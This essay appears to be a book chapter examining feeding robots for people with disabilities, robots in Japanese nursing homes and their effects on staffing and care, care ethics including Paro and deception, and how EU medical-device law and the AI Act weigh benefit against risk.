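A robot that handles all these steps saves the user effort, but it can make a mistake at each one. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) asked people with mobility impairments how much they wanted to leave to the robot. Ten people aged 28 to 57 came to the laboratory and ate apple, strawberry and melon from its fork. Eight others watched videos of an actor using the robot.

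In the first experiment, the participants named a fruit and the robot fed it to them. They tried two speeds and two ways of giving commands, alone and with a carer eating beside them. They rated voice commands higher when they ate alone, but rated a touchscreen or button higher on most questions when they ate with the carer. One participant said speaking to the robot interrupted the conversation, though another liked being able to tell it what he wanted and carry on talking.

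The fast setting moved the arm's joints four times as fast as the slow one for most of the journey, but only twice as fast near the face. Ratings for the two speeds did not differ significantly. They tended to favour the fast setting when people ate alone, but people tended to feel safer with the slow one when they ate with others, perhaps because they weren't watching the arm.

The second experiment compared levels of autonomy. In the low-autonomy version, the user chose the skewering angle, the delivery angle and when to start feeding. Three other versions each automated one of these choices. The researchers also ran each automated version with a deliberate mistake, which the robot corrected on its next try.

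Participants found low autonomy more work than the fully automatic feeding they had tried earlier, but they showed no clear preference for automating one step. The study's conclusion that more autonomy is not always better therefore rests on the lack of a clear preference among ten people, which doesn't show that they preferred control. The comparison also favoured the user's choices, because the researchers had tuned the robot so that these would succeed and put all the deliberate errors in the automated versions.

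Some autonomy is better than none. One participant, who had a robot arm without any automatic functions, said it would take him about 45 minutes to feed himself one piece of fruit. The average trial in the study took a minute and a half.

On average, participants would tolerate failed pick-ups about 30% and failed deliveries about 25% of the time. None noticed the timing error, a five-second delay. Engineers could work hard to remove such a delay without users feeling any benefit.

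The six participants with more severe impairments gave higher ratings on the autonomy questions than the other four. The analysis found no sign that this gap depended on the robot's level of autonomy, so the higher ratings don't show that they wanted more automation. They also found the robot more useful in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people with milder impairments expect more of a robot, which makes sense if they have better alternatives. One man with a very high spinal injury, however, did want to give a single command and leave everything else except the speed to the robot.

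### Meals outside the laboratory

Nanavati and colleagues took their robot to a university cafeteria, offices and conference rooms, where six people, including co-author Jonathan Ko, ate meals of their choice. The last column converts each user's answers to a standard usability questionnaire into a letter grade, where C is average.

| User | Bites eaten | Median time per bite | Successful pick-ups | Researcher interventions | Usability grade |
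|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 2 min 26 s | 79% | 1 | D |
| 2 | 24 | 1 min 10 s | 65% | 10 | C |
| 3 | 31 | 1 min 0 s | 69% | 7 | F |
| 4 | 30 | 1 min 10 s | 88% | 3 | A+ |
| 5 | 23 | 1 min 15 s | 79% | 1 | B+ |
| Ko | 14 | 1 min 41 s | 78% | 2 | A |

People without disabilities take 18 to 30 seconds per bite, so the robot was slow even after the team sped it up after the first meal. But the person with the quickest bites gave it the worst grade, and Ko gave it an A although his bites were the second slowest. The third user could already feed himself in a way that did much of what the robot does, so a robot that took a minute per bite offered him little.

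The robot's speed also accounts for only part of a meal's length. At the median time per bite, the second user's 24 bites took about 28 minutes of a 55-minute meal. Conversation, failed attempts and other pauses took up the rest. A robot twice as fast would have saved about 14 minutes.

Ko then used the robot at home for five days and ate ten meals with it. In the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025), Nanavati explains that such trials are useful because laboratory tests can isolate a component but miss the variety of real meals. The robot was less reliable on its own at Ko's home. It automatically picked up at least 80% of bites in only five of the ten meals and automatically delivered at least 80% in six.

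Partly because of poor lighting, the camera sometimes mistook reflections on Ko's forehead for a face, so a carer put a cap on him. When he didn't trust the robot near his eyes, he steered it himself. He found a resting position from which turning a single joint would bring the fork to his mouth, so he could steer with one button. Ko was already watching the food and took control whenever he wanted, unlike a surgeon who has to take over from an autonomous robot in an emergency.

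Ko said that eating this way might take three times as long, but that he wouldn't be frustrated while doing it. An occupational therapist judged that with the robot he needed supervision during meals, whereas before he had depended on a carer. He had also hoped to eat while working, but he couldn't, because he had to watch the robot and he types by dictation, which is impossible while chewing. He valued control at dinner but would have liked a robot that needed less attention when he was at his desk.

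### From a spoken request to a setting

Ko changed the robot's behaviour through a settings menu. He could adjust the arm's positions, its distance from his mouth, its speed near his face and whether it waited for him between steps, then try the new motion at once. In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) let users make such changes in ordinary language. They first interviewed 21 people who need help with eating and collected 46 kinds of request. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as it could until just before it reached their head. Another had a breathing tube in the neck and had to eat slowly.

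FEAST can meet 36 of the 46 kinds of request. It represents each skill, such as picking up a bite, as a behaviour tree, a chart of steps and conditions that the robot works through. The steps have named settings with permitted values. Speed can be low, medium or high, for instance, and the wait before the robot continues automatically can be 5 to 100 seconds. A request goes through four stages:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, turns the user's words into changes to named settings.
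2. A program checks that the settings exist. If they don't, the model gets up to three more tries.
3. The program checks the changes against the permitted values and either applies them or reports a failure.
4. The language model writes a short summary for the user.

Users can also invent gestures. They record three to five examples of the gesture and the same number of other movements, and the language model writes a program that tells them apart. Benjamin Howe, a co-author with a spinal cord injury and very little neck movement, wanted to talk during a meal without setting off the robot, so he created a signal of holding his mouth open for five seconds.

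In January 2025, Howe and another co-author, Aimee Whitneck, who has multiple sclerosis, each used FEAST for three meals at home: one alone, one watching television and one in company. Over the six meals, the robot succeeded in 106 of 122 attempts to pick up food and 70 of 76 attempts to deliver it. The researchers intervened 18 times. Eight interventions involved the web interface and seven involved hardware, including a damaged marker on the mug handle that made the robot miss the drink. Jenamani and colleagues consider an 80% success rate for pick-ups sufficient. They cite the 2020 study for this figure, but its participants' average answer implies 70%.

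These figures leave out two meals that Howe did not finish. He ran out of time for one, and the team stopped the other because the robot fell, probably after a drop in voltage. It also fell during one of the six counted meals, after giving him a drink. The team reports that the robot remained safe after the aborted meal and that they tested it thoroughly before continuing. Still, a success rate per bite does not distinguish a dropped nugget from a falling arm.

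Both users felt more independent and more in control with the system than with their professional carers. But they had worked with the designers since 2022, so other people might find the system harder to use. An occupational therapist who had not helped develop it set up ten imagined situations and preferred the personalised version in all of them.

### Limits the user cannot change

FEAST comes close to the design suggested earlier for colonoscopy, in which the patient adjusts comfort within a fixed safety limit. Users can't set a value outside the permitted range, and they can add only three kinds of step: a pause, a wait for a gesture, and a retreat from positions the team has tested. The robot also stops if it detects a head outside the expected zone, an unexpected collision or a failed sensor. The fork has a weak point that breaks under too much force, leaving only the tip in the mouth.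 Nanavati and colleagues' robot stops if it meets more than one newton of force on its way to the face, roughly the weight of a small apple. Both systems give the user an emergency stop.

These constraints don't suit every user. Whitneck asked the robot to bring everything as close as possible, but it stopped at the 7 cm limit, which was too far for Whitneck to take a bite. An experimenter then lowered the limit to 6 cm. At home without a researcher, the safety limit would have kept a user in this position from eating.

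Some limits on a robot's settings have little to do with safety. During a meal with other people, Whitneck set the robot to wait 100 seconds before continuing, and spent the conversation watching the countdown. Whitneck said the wait would be much longer next time, but 100 seconds is the top of the range that the paper gives for this kind of setting. A maximum waiting time doesn't protect anyone from the arm, and removing it would only make the meal slower.

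The checks also don't show whether a permitted change is the one the user meant. Whitneck asked to use a button to end a sip, and the language model applied the button to food and face wiping as well. It took five requests and two questions to get the right combination. The occupational therapist had a similar problem when the system would not bring a wipe within 3 cm of the face and gave 15 cm as its closest distance. For Whitneck, it had given a distance of about 7 cm. Either the limits differed or one of the answers was wrong, and Jenamani and colleagues warn that the explanations come from a language model that can make things up.

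### Effort, guilt and risky choices

Settings give users control only if they have the energy to change them. Ko liked the menu, but when the researchers discussed letting him define the obstacles around him, he told them to automate that completely. Whitneck thought setting every preference for each new situation would be tiring, and suggested describing the surroundings and letting the robot propose initial settings. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) tests ways to reduce this work for people with paralysis when they set preferences for a robot's speed, distance and notifications. Its kitchen task does not include feeding, where a wrong guess about the user's preferences would matter more.

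Setting up a robot may still be worth the effort because it changes how automation feels to the user. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, participants kept a strong sense of agency with a household robot that acted by itself, as long as they had programmed it. When the risk was high, as in making a snack for a child with allergies, they wanted more direct control. A feeding robot could likewise repeat a routine the user has set up and ask again before doing anything unusual.

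A harder objection is that users' choices may not be free. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when people have learned to want what their circumstances allow. Someone who has spent years watching carers wait may choose the fastest setting to spare them, or choose the robot over a carer whose company they enjoy. Nanavati and colleagues report that meals with a carer can make people feel pressured or burdensome. Ko said that without the researchers present he would have left the plate out all day and taken a bite every half hour, "guilt-free". He also expected his carers to feed him themselves if the robot took too long to set up, and thought that would be reasonable.

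The designers respond by sharing decisions with disabled people from the start. Ko, Howe and Whitneck tested the robots and helped to decide what they could do. They therefore have a say in which options exist, but this doesn't remove the guilt that may affect which one they pick.

It would be a mistake to override a user's preference for a faster pace just because it is influenced by a waiting carer. People without disabilities also eat faster when others are waiting, and nobody stops them. Overruling a disabled person would take more control from someone who already has little. A care provider can instead cut the time it takes to set up the robot and give carers something else to do during the meal, as when one of Ko's carers did the laundry. The provider could also compare the settings a person chooses alone with those they choose while a carer waits. If the person slows the robot down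 once the carer has left, the faster pace was probably for the carer's benefit.

FEAST's speed limits protect the user from the arm, but they don't prevent choking. A gentle arm can still bring food too often if someone who has difficulty swallowing asks for bites in quick succession. The system also let the occupational therapist switch off the open-mouth signal, so that each bite would start automatically. We can't tell from the permitted values whether that is safe for a particular person. Sensors like those in *WAFFLE*, which make the robot pause while someone chews, would help, but a person who has stopped chewing may not have swallowed.

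Disability advocates defend the "dignity of risk", the freedom to take risks that other adults take without asking permission. Competent adults may refuse medicine, so it would be odd to forbid them to eat quickly. This argument is most convincing when the robot stops outside the mouth, because the user still has to lean forward and take each bite. If the user can't move their neck, the robot puts the food in their mouth, and they may be unable to turn away or call out while coughing. For these users, the robot should require a new signal before every bite, however fast they want the arm to move. They could agree on a minimum interval between bites with a swallowing specialist, and change it later if they find it too cautious.

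## Robots in Japanese nursing homes: saved labour and the quality of care

A feeding robot helps the person it feeds, but nursing homes buy lifting robots, bed sensors and robot companions largely to relieve staff, who may benefit more than residents do. Evidence from Japan, where such robots are now fairly common, seems to conflict. An anthropologist watched three robots fail in one home, while economists who surveyed hundreds of homes found that those with robots had more staff and fewer pressure sores among residents.

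### Why Japan subsidised care robots

In 2024, 29.3% of people in Japan were 65 or older, and officials project a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) gives low pay and hard physical work as the usual explanations for the shortage. In 2017 care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, compared with an average minimum wage of 902 yen. In a ministry survey, 14.3% of those who had left their jobs cited lower back pain.

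The government hoped that robots would help keep care workers in the job. Its 2015 Robot Strategy aimed to lower workers' risk of back pain from moving residents and to raise the share of people who want to use robots in care from 60% to 80%. The second target measures willingness to use robots, so it could be met without improving anyone's care.

In 2013 two ministries began paying companies to develop care robots. From 2015 the central government also gave prefectures money they could use to subsidize robots for nursing homes. A subsidy typically covered half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). Because of this cap, it helped a good deal with a cheap sensor but not much with an expensive lifting machine.

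By 2017, 26% of the 857 homes that Eggleston and colleagues studied had at least one robot. The official list of care robots includes monitoring systems, which most people would probably call sensors.

| Type of robot | Share of homes, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring (for example, alerting staff when a resident leaves the bed) | 14.9% |
| Transfer aids for lifting and moving residents | 7.7% |
| Help with walking, toileting or bathing | 5.3% |
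| Communication and comfort | 2.8% |

### Three robots in one home

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home he calls Sakura, observing how staff worked before, during and after the use of robots there. He describes this research in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) and discusses it with Danely, a fellow anthropologist, in *Relatives and Robots*.

Sakura's care workers rejected Hug, a lifting robot, perhaps more firmly than the other two robots, although it looked like the easiest to justify. More than 80% of the workers reported back pain, and they lifted residents by hand, some of them eight times a day. Fetching Hug took time, but the workers also wanted to care with their own hands and thought it disrespectful to move a resident by machine, "like a piece of luggage", as one of them put it.

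Pepper, a humanoid robot, led exercise sessions, but a worker had to start it up, bring it to the front of the room, and stand beside it copying its movements so that the residents would join in. Workers also had to watch Paro, the robot seal. One resident tried to pull off its fur, and another became so attached that she wouldn't eat or go to bed without it. The home's director concluded that none of the three robots had saved enough labour, and the home stopped using them.

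Staff also had to clean, store, update and move the machines. Wright found that this manual work displaced the skilled part of the job, talking and building relationships with residents. He calls the thinking behind the robots "algorithmic care" because it treats care as separate steps for moving, feeding and cleaning a body. Sakura's workers talked instead about *yorisou*, which Danely translates as "snuggling up", but the robots left them further from the residents.

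The workers did not dislike technology in general. They kept their records on iPads, and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners because nobody wanted to clean the floors.

We can't tell from one home how often robots fail in this way, but Sakura was probably not a rare exception. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver*, a Japanese case study, cites a report that about half of the facilities with such equipment did not seem to use it effectively. But some homes keep their robots. *Identification of care tasks for the use of wearable transfer support robots* is a study of two homes that had used wearable lifting aids every day for more than two years.

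### Separating the robot from the home that buys it

A survey can cover far more homes than an anthropologist can, but it must account for homes choosing whether to buy robots. In the 2017 data, the homes that bought them were larger, owned more lifting equipment of other kinds and more often had a human resources manager. They were also more likely to say they were trying to raise wages to keep staff. Such homes might keep their workers even without robots.

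Eggleston and colleagues therefore used the subsidies as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes a home's chance of buying a robot but has no other connection with its staffing. Each prefecture planned in advance how many robots to subsidise, from none to 1.16 per nursing home. The researchers first predicted how likely each home was to have a robot, using this plan and other known facts about the home and its area. They then related staffing to the prediction instead of the actual purchase, because an unusually good manager may well buy a robot but has no influence on the prefecture's plan.

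In an invented example, 35% of homes have robots where subsidies are generous and 20% where they are not, and the average home employs 83 people in the generous areas and 80 elsewhere. If the subsidies affect staffing only through robots, the 15% of homes that bought robots because of the subsidies must account for all three extra workers per home. Those homes must have added an average of 3 / 0.15 = 20 workers each, an increase of 25%.

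The division also magnifies mistakes. If one of the three extra workers came from a recruitment grant, the real effect would be 13 workers per home instead of 20. This is a serious concern because the robot subsidies came from a general fund for improving care, which prefectures could also spend on other things. Eggleston and colleagues controlled for whether a prefecture also paid to recruit workers or improve facilities, and they found similar labour markets in prefectures with and without robot subsidies. These checks are sensible, but an unrecorded difference could still bias the result.

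### More staff on flexible contracts

In a simple comparison, homes with robots had 3% to 8% more staff. With the instrument, the estimates rose to 28% more care workers, 39% more nurses and 26% more staff overall. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that the simple comparison gives too low an estimate because homes turn to robots when they struggle to recruit. Managers of homes with robots were also less likely to describe staff retention as a problem.

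The whole increase was in non-regular staff, who have flexible contracts, fewer benefits and often part-time hours. The number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled, from an average of about 12. The estimates for regular staff were negative but too uncertain to count as a decline.

These figures are headcounts because the survey did not record hours. If a home replaces one full-time worker with two who each work half the week, it has more staff but provides no more care. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on full-time-equivalent staffing may be neutral.

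If hours did rise, it would be hard to call that saving labour. The homes were nearly full, and robots had no significant effect on their revenue growth, so they probably weren't looking after many more people. The law requires one care worker or nurse for every three residents, and the average home had far more than that, so homes could have used the robots to cut staff. On average, they don't seem to have done so. The robots may have made hard jobs more bearable, which matters in a labour shortage, but this differs from doing the same work with fewer people.

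The study's results changed between versions, which is a reason not to rely on the exact percentages. An abstract that Stanford HAI published for a 2020 talk reports little effect on total staffing and higher turnover among regular care workers. A 2021 version, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka's *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, reports more jobs and fewer retention problems, but lower monthly wages for regular nurses. The shift towards non-regular staff is the most reliable result because it appears in all three versions.

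*Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, an announcement from the lead author's research centre, Shorenstein APARC, states too confidently that the study's method isolates the causal effect. It also describes a comparison of staffing trends, but the staffing data come from a single year. The study appeared in a journal in August 2026, nine years after the survey, so it covers an early generation of robots.

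### Restraint, pressure sores and falls

Three of the same economists, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, surveyed homes in early 2020 and again in 2022. Their paper, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2025), follows homes over time and controls for their size, management and location, but it has no instrumental variable. If a home appointed a better manager who bought robots and also reduced pressure sores, the reduction could look like an effect of the robots.

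In their summary for the Cato Institute, the economists report much smaller staffing effects. A 10% increase in robots was associated with a 0.24% increase in total employment. Doubling the number of monitoring robots, from an average of 7.7 per home, was associated with about 1.2 more care workers or nurses. Fewer employees left as homes added robots.

Homes that adopted robots also used physical restraint less and had fewer pressure sores, especially if they had monitoring robots. ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024), a summary of the working paper, reports 26% fewer pressure sores and 7% fewer night-time falls.

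The drop in restraint makes sense because bed sensors give staff an alternative to restraining confused residents who they fear will get up at night and fall. Most people would probably accept continuous monitoring in place of restraint, but a resident who could already move freely gains less from the sensor and loses some privacy.

A sensor can't turn anyone over in bed, so it can affect pressure sores only by changing what staff do. Lee and colleagues found that robots took over a growing share of certain tasks, letting workers shift their effort to what the paper calls "human touch" tasks. In a government survey cited by Eggleston and colleagues, 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots reported visiting residents' rooms less often. Fewer checks at night may let residents sleep, but fewer visits during the day could leave a lonely resident with less human contact, which a count of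 pressure sores would not measure.

Robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls. This illustrates the trade-off between independence and safety, since a home can prevent most falls by keeping people in their chairs. The number of falls is a poor measure of care unless it is reported with the use of restraint, because a home with a few more falls and much less restraint may be treating its residents better.

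The benefits for workers were uneven. Engineers Ireland's *Study using robots in nursing homes brings about higher staff retention* reports Lee's observation that robots were associated with more demand for part-time, less experienced employees and less demand for experienced ones. Residents benefit from lower turnover partly because staff who stay know them well, so this shift could undo some of that gain.

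### How both accounts can be right

Wright and the economists mostly studied different machines. Only 3.3% of homes in the 2017 survey had a non-wearable lifting robot like Hug, and 2.8% had a communication robot. The best results in the later survey came from monitoring robots, which Sakura's trial didn't include. Staff don't have to move a bed sensor around the home or stand next to it copying its movements.

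The average saving can also be positive when many homes lose time. If a robot saves 20 minutes per shift in three homes and wastes 20 in a fourth, the average saving is 10 minutes, but the fourth home is still right to send the robot back. The surveys can estimate the average, while Wright can explain what went wrong in one home.

The two kinds of research also measure different things. A survey of staff numbers counts a worker who spends the afternoon operating Pepper the same as one who spends it talking to residents. Homes might employ more people because robots make the job easier, or because robots create extra work. Staff numbers alone don't show which explanation is right, although lower turnover and fewer pressure sores favour the first.

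Survey results also depend on who answers. The economists surveyed more than 700 managers in January 2020, and 72.1% agreed that monitoring robots relieve workers' mental stress. In the government survey, only 42% of workers who had used monitoring robots said the robots reduced the psychological burden. The questions weren't identical, but night-shift workers can probably judge how they feel about the sensors better than a manager who has just bought them.

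Lee and colleagues conclude that robots free workers for human contact, but Wright found that robots got in the way of it. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* supports Lee and colleagues, even for lifting. It reports that with long-term use of transfer equipment, caregivers spoke to the resident more often and both smiled more. A lifting machine can evidently have either effect, depending on the machine and how much attention it demands. Training may matter too, but *Issues in applications of nursing care robots*, published in 2025, found hardly any research on how Japanese care workers learn to use these machines.

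### When efficiency is a fair test

Sakura gave up a robot seal, a humanoid and a lifting robot but kept its robot vacuum cleaners. *When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) helps explain this by distinguishing goal-directed from practice-oriented activities. People do a goal-directed activity, such as driving to work, for a result outside the activity itself. The point of a practice-oriented activity lies largely in doing it, as when friends meet for a drink even though they could quench their thirst faster alone.

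Efficiency is a fair test of a goal-directed activity, which is done only for its result. The only reason to vacuum a care home is to clean the floors, so a machine that does this with less staff time is better. A practice-oriented activity is worthwhile partly in itself, so spending less time on it can take away some of its value.

Most care is a mixture, so Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe recommend describing each activity in enough detail to identify the parts a robot could do. Their clearest example is collecting urine samples from children having chemotherapy, because the drugs pass into the urine and can harm nurses through the skin. They propose a robot that collects the sample so that the nurse avoids this danger. The nurse still sees the child, because the robot requires the nurse to confirm being present, and it reports back before the sample goes to the laboratory.

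The physical task in lifting a resident is to move them from bed to wheelchair safely and at a suitable speed. During the lift, a carer also makes eye contact, notices new weakness in a leg and earns the resident's trust. That trust helps later, when the carer needs an honest answer about symptoms.

Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe think that these sides of lifting, unlike those of sample collection, can't be physically separated. This seems too pessimistic. A machine can take the weight while the carer stays beside the resident and talks, and the research on smiles and conversation suggests this sometimes happens. The arrangement fails if the carer has to watch the machine instead of the resident. A home could check this before buying by filming a few lifts and timing how long the carer looks at the machine and at the resident.

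Robot-assisted lifts should also be compared with the manual lifts residents actually get. Two exhausted workers who lift someone out of bed in silence build little trust. Residents may also benefit from the robot in other ways. *A rise-assisting robot extends life space and improves facial expressions* reports that Resyone, a bed that partly converts into a wheelchair, helped even residents with severe care needs get out and about more.

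Feeding can be divided in a similar way, with the robot moving the spoon while a carer or friend keeps the resident company. But if the home sends the carer to another room as soon as the robot works, the resident eats alone. Whether the robot makes the meal better or worse therefore depends on how the home uses the time it saves.

Keeping residents company has no comparable part that a robot could take over. A robot could arrange a visit or play music during it, but the purpose of a visit is the visitor's presence. It would make no sense to judge how well a home keeps its residents company by the number of visits per hour.

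### A resident who prefers the machine

Some people may prefer a machine to a human carer for intimate care, although care ethicists tend to assume otherwise. For example, a woman who needs help getting onto the toilet might not want it from a carer she will see again at lunch. She might see the help simply as a way of getting to the toilet, and another person's presence as the worst part of it.

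Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe would respect her choice. They argue that both descriptions of the activity are legitimate, so no expert can prove her wrong. Insisting on lifting this woman by hand would be disrespectful, even though the workers at Sakura thought it was disrespectful to lift people by machine. A machine also can't be rude to her out of tiredness, which Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, following the robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey, count as an advantage for dignity.

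Her choice carries a medical risk, because the carer loses a regular chance to notice a sore or a weakening leg. The home could arrange a separate check at a time she agrees to. This would take up some of the saved time, but it would protect her health without requiring her to have someone with her in the bathroom every day.

Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe accept limits on residents' freedom to choose between human and machine care, because staff, rules and other residents make it impossible for a nursing home to satisfy every preference. This is reasonable, but it will probably favour machines. They save staff time, so a home under pressure will find it much easier to grant a request for a machine than a request for a person. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe see this danger and call for social and economic conditions that keep human care available to those who want it. Without those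 conditions, a home could say its residents prefer machines when nobody had offered them an alternative.

The opposite request is also difficult. Another resident may want a person to do every lift, but her carer may have a bad back. The risk to the carer counts in favour of using a machine, as the danger to the nurse does in the urine example. The resident has a strong claim to the carer's presence and attention, but not to a lift that injures the carer. Using a hoist while the carer stays beside her would give the resident most of what she wants.

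### What caregivers said in 2026

In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people with healthcare experience about four types of robot. About half lived in the United States and the rest in Mexico or Chile. They watched a short video of each robot and answered on seven-point scales. The table gives the average for the United States first, then for Mexico and Chile.

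| Robot | Useful at work | Ethical judgement | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers supplies | 5.04 / 5.39 | 6.11 / 6.21 | 4.85 / 3.67 |
| Helps patients into bed | 4.68 / 5.15 | 5.82 / 6.15 | 4.35 / 3.74 |
| Monitors vital signs | 5.00 / 5.45 | 5.85 / 6.07 | 4.52 / 3.78 |
| Assists with walking | 4.83 / 5.28 | 6.16 / 6.45 | 4.34 / 3.55 |

Participants considered the bed-transfer robot less useful than the delivery and monitoring robots. One complained that it would still need watching, so a carer with many patients could lose time. Wright saw something similar at Sakura. But the differences between the robots were small, and the type of robot explained only 1.6% of the variation in ethical judgements and less than 1% in the other ratings.

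Londoño and colleagues conclude that caregivers accept robots more readily for logistical and physical work than for tasks with a lot of personal interaction. The ratings can't really test this, because none of the four robots fed patients or kept them company. The robot that assists with walking received the best ethical ratings even though it is strapped to the body, so people did not simply object to machines that touch patients. Perhaps it matters that this robot helps patients do something themselves, while the bed robot moves them.

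People also did not always intend to use robots they approved of. Participants in Mexico and Chile rated all four robots above 6 for ethics, but rated their own intention to use one within the next two years below the midpoint of 4. Many may not expect their employer to buy one. They also rated the robots from short videos, as did the care-home staff who compared delivery robots, whereas Sakura's staff judged theirs after working with them.

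### Paro and people with dementia

Participants in both groups were wary of robots in psychiatric and children's wards, because patients there may not understand what the machine is. A person with dementia may likewise think Paro is alive, because it moves, makes sounds and responds to touch. In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued more generally that people must delude themselves about their relationship with a robot pet to benefit much from it.

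Some people enjoy Paro, a robotic seal, without mistaking it for a live animal, just as adults can talk to a doll or a car while knowing what it is. The charge of deception is strongest when a resident believes that the seal is an animal that needs her, and staff encourage the belief because it keeps her quiet.

In the best-known large trial of the robotic seal Paro, Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 28 Australian care homes, with 415 residents who had dementia, to Paro, an identical seal with its robotic functions switched off, or usual care. Residents looked at and talked to the working robot more than the switched-off one, but it had no other clear advantage over the switched-off seal. In video recordings, Paro did better than usual care on pleasure and agitation, but a standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference between the groups.

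Paro's movement and sounds make it seem alive, so they also account for most of the possible deception. In this trial they increased residents' attention but had little other effect that the researchers could measure. A soft toy may therefore offer much of the comfort with less pretence, and for much less money, to a resident who would be upset to learn that Paro is not alive. But an hour of interest in a robot seal may be worth having for its own sake if a resident otherwise sits in silence, and taking it away on principle would be harsh.

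Staff can avoid the worst of the deception by not telling residents that Paro is alive and by answering honestly if they ask. A resident with severe dementia may still believe that Paro is alive and forget every correction. Correcting her each afternoon would distress her and leave her no better informed, so it is kinder to stop.

Attachment seems a bigger risk than false belief. The woman at Sakura who would not eat or sleep without Paro might have scored very well for engagement during a session, but the home later gave the robot up. Before introducing Paro, a home should decide what it will do when the robot breaks or the trial ends. It should also keep track of how often people visit residents who have one. If visits become less frequent, the robot is saving labour by replacing the human company it was meant to supplement.

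## How European and American rules weigh performance against protection

German inspectors certified ROBODOC in 1994 without proof that it helped patients. European law now requires manufacturers of medical robots to provide evidence of both benefit and safety, and independent inspectors weigh the benefits against the risks before most of these robots go on sale. American regulators make a similar judgment for new kinds of device, but they often accept a comparison with a product already on the market instead.

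### The benefit–risk test in European device law

The European Union's main rules for medical devices are in *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation. Under the general safety and performance requirements in Annex I, a device must perform as its manufacturer intends, and its risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. The regulation defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. It defines clinical benefit mainly as a positive effect on health, which the manufacturer must express in measurable outcomes that matter to patients.

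The Regulation gives no weights for this comparison. The manufacturer proposes a balance, and for all but the lowest-risk devices it is checked by a notified body, an inspection organisation that a national authority appoints. If a robot shortens an operation, the manufacturer can claim less time under anaesthetic as a benefit, but a hospital's savings on staff don't make up for a risk to the patient.

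Manufacturers can't freely choose how to reduce a risk, because Annex I puts the methods in a fixed order:

1. Safe design and manufacture. A colonoscopy robot could have a soft body that can't press hard on the bowel.
2. Protective measures against the risks that remain, such as an alarm or an automatic stop above a certain force.
3. Warnings and, where appropriate, training for users.

A manufacturer can't substitute a warning in the manual for a safer design it could have built. But Annex I requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible only where this doesn't worsen the balance of benefit and risk. For example, it doesn't require a force limit so low that a colonoscope can't pass tight bends, because doctors would then miss cancers.

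In the terms introduced for the lifting robot, acceptable risk is a constraint and the order of controls is a priority ordering. Someone still has to weigh benefit against risk to decide how much risk is acceptable.

European Union law requires manufacturers to keep weighing performance against protection after a robot goes on sale. They must use information from production and from patients' experience to update their estimates of each hazard, and change the controls if necessary. The dislocations after ROBODOC surgery are the kind of information this duty covers, but manufacturers can use it only if someone counts the cases.

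### Risk management and human oversight in the AI Act

The AI Act, a general law from 2024, adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this includes medical devices if the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and the device needs third-party assessment. Most AI-enabled devices meet both conditions. The exceptions are devices that manufacturers may certify themselves, including some in class I, the lowest risk class. A feeding arm might qualify as class I, and the software that steers a fork towards someone's face would then not be subject to the high-risk duties.

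Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. The provider, who is usually the manufacturer, must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the system against measures and thresholds defined in advance. Providers must apply risk controls in almost the same order as under medical device law. However, Article 9 covers risks to fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and it requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but does not mention benefits. Manufacturers may combine the two risk management systems, so one analysis will probably serve for both.

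Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The measures have to suit the risks, the setting and the robot's level of autonomy. Overseers need to be able to:

- understand the system's limits and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much;
- disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

Article 14 doesn't require a surgeon to approve each step. A stop button may be enough for a robot that holds a camera but far too little for one that cuts, and the manufacturer has to justify the form of oversight it chooses.

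### Which AI duties apply in December 2026

Articles 9 and 14 don't yet bind manufacturers of medical robots. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties for medical devices by a year. The legislators said that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| AI Act duty | Starting date |
|---|---|
| Don't use AI that manipulates people or exploits their age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
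| Support staff in learning about the AI they use | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Design AI that interacts with people so that they know it is AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Meet the high-risk duties for medical devices, including risk management and human oversight | 2 August 2028 |

For surgical robots, device law remains the main protection until August 2028. The duties already in force matter more in homes, where a companion robot may talk to someone who is confused about what it is. The ban on exploiting a disability could apply to a medication robot that frightens a patient with dementia into taking a harmful dose, but ordinary nagging is unlikely to meet the threshold.

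A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a model before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include robots for many public hospitals, have to comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption spares manufacturers from recertifying machines already in use, but it also discourages significant redesigns, since these bring in all the new duties. A company might therefore hold back a safer planner.

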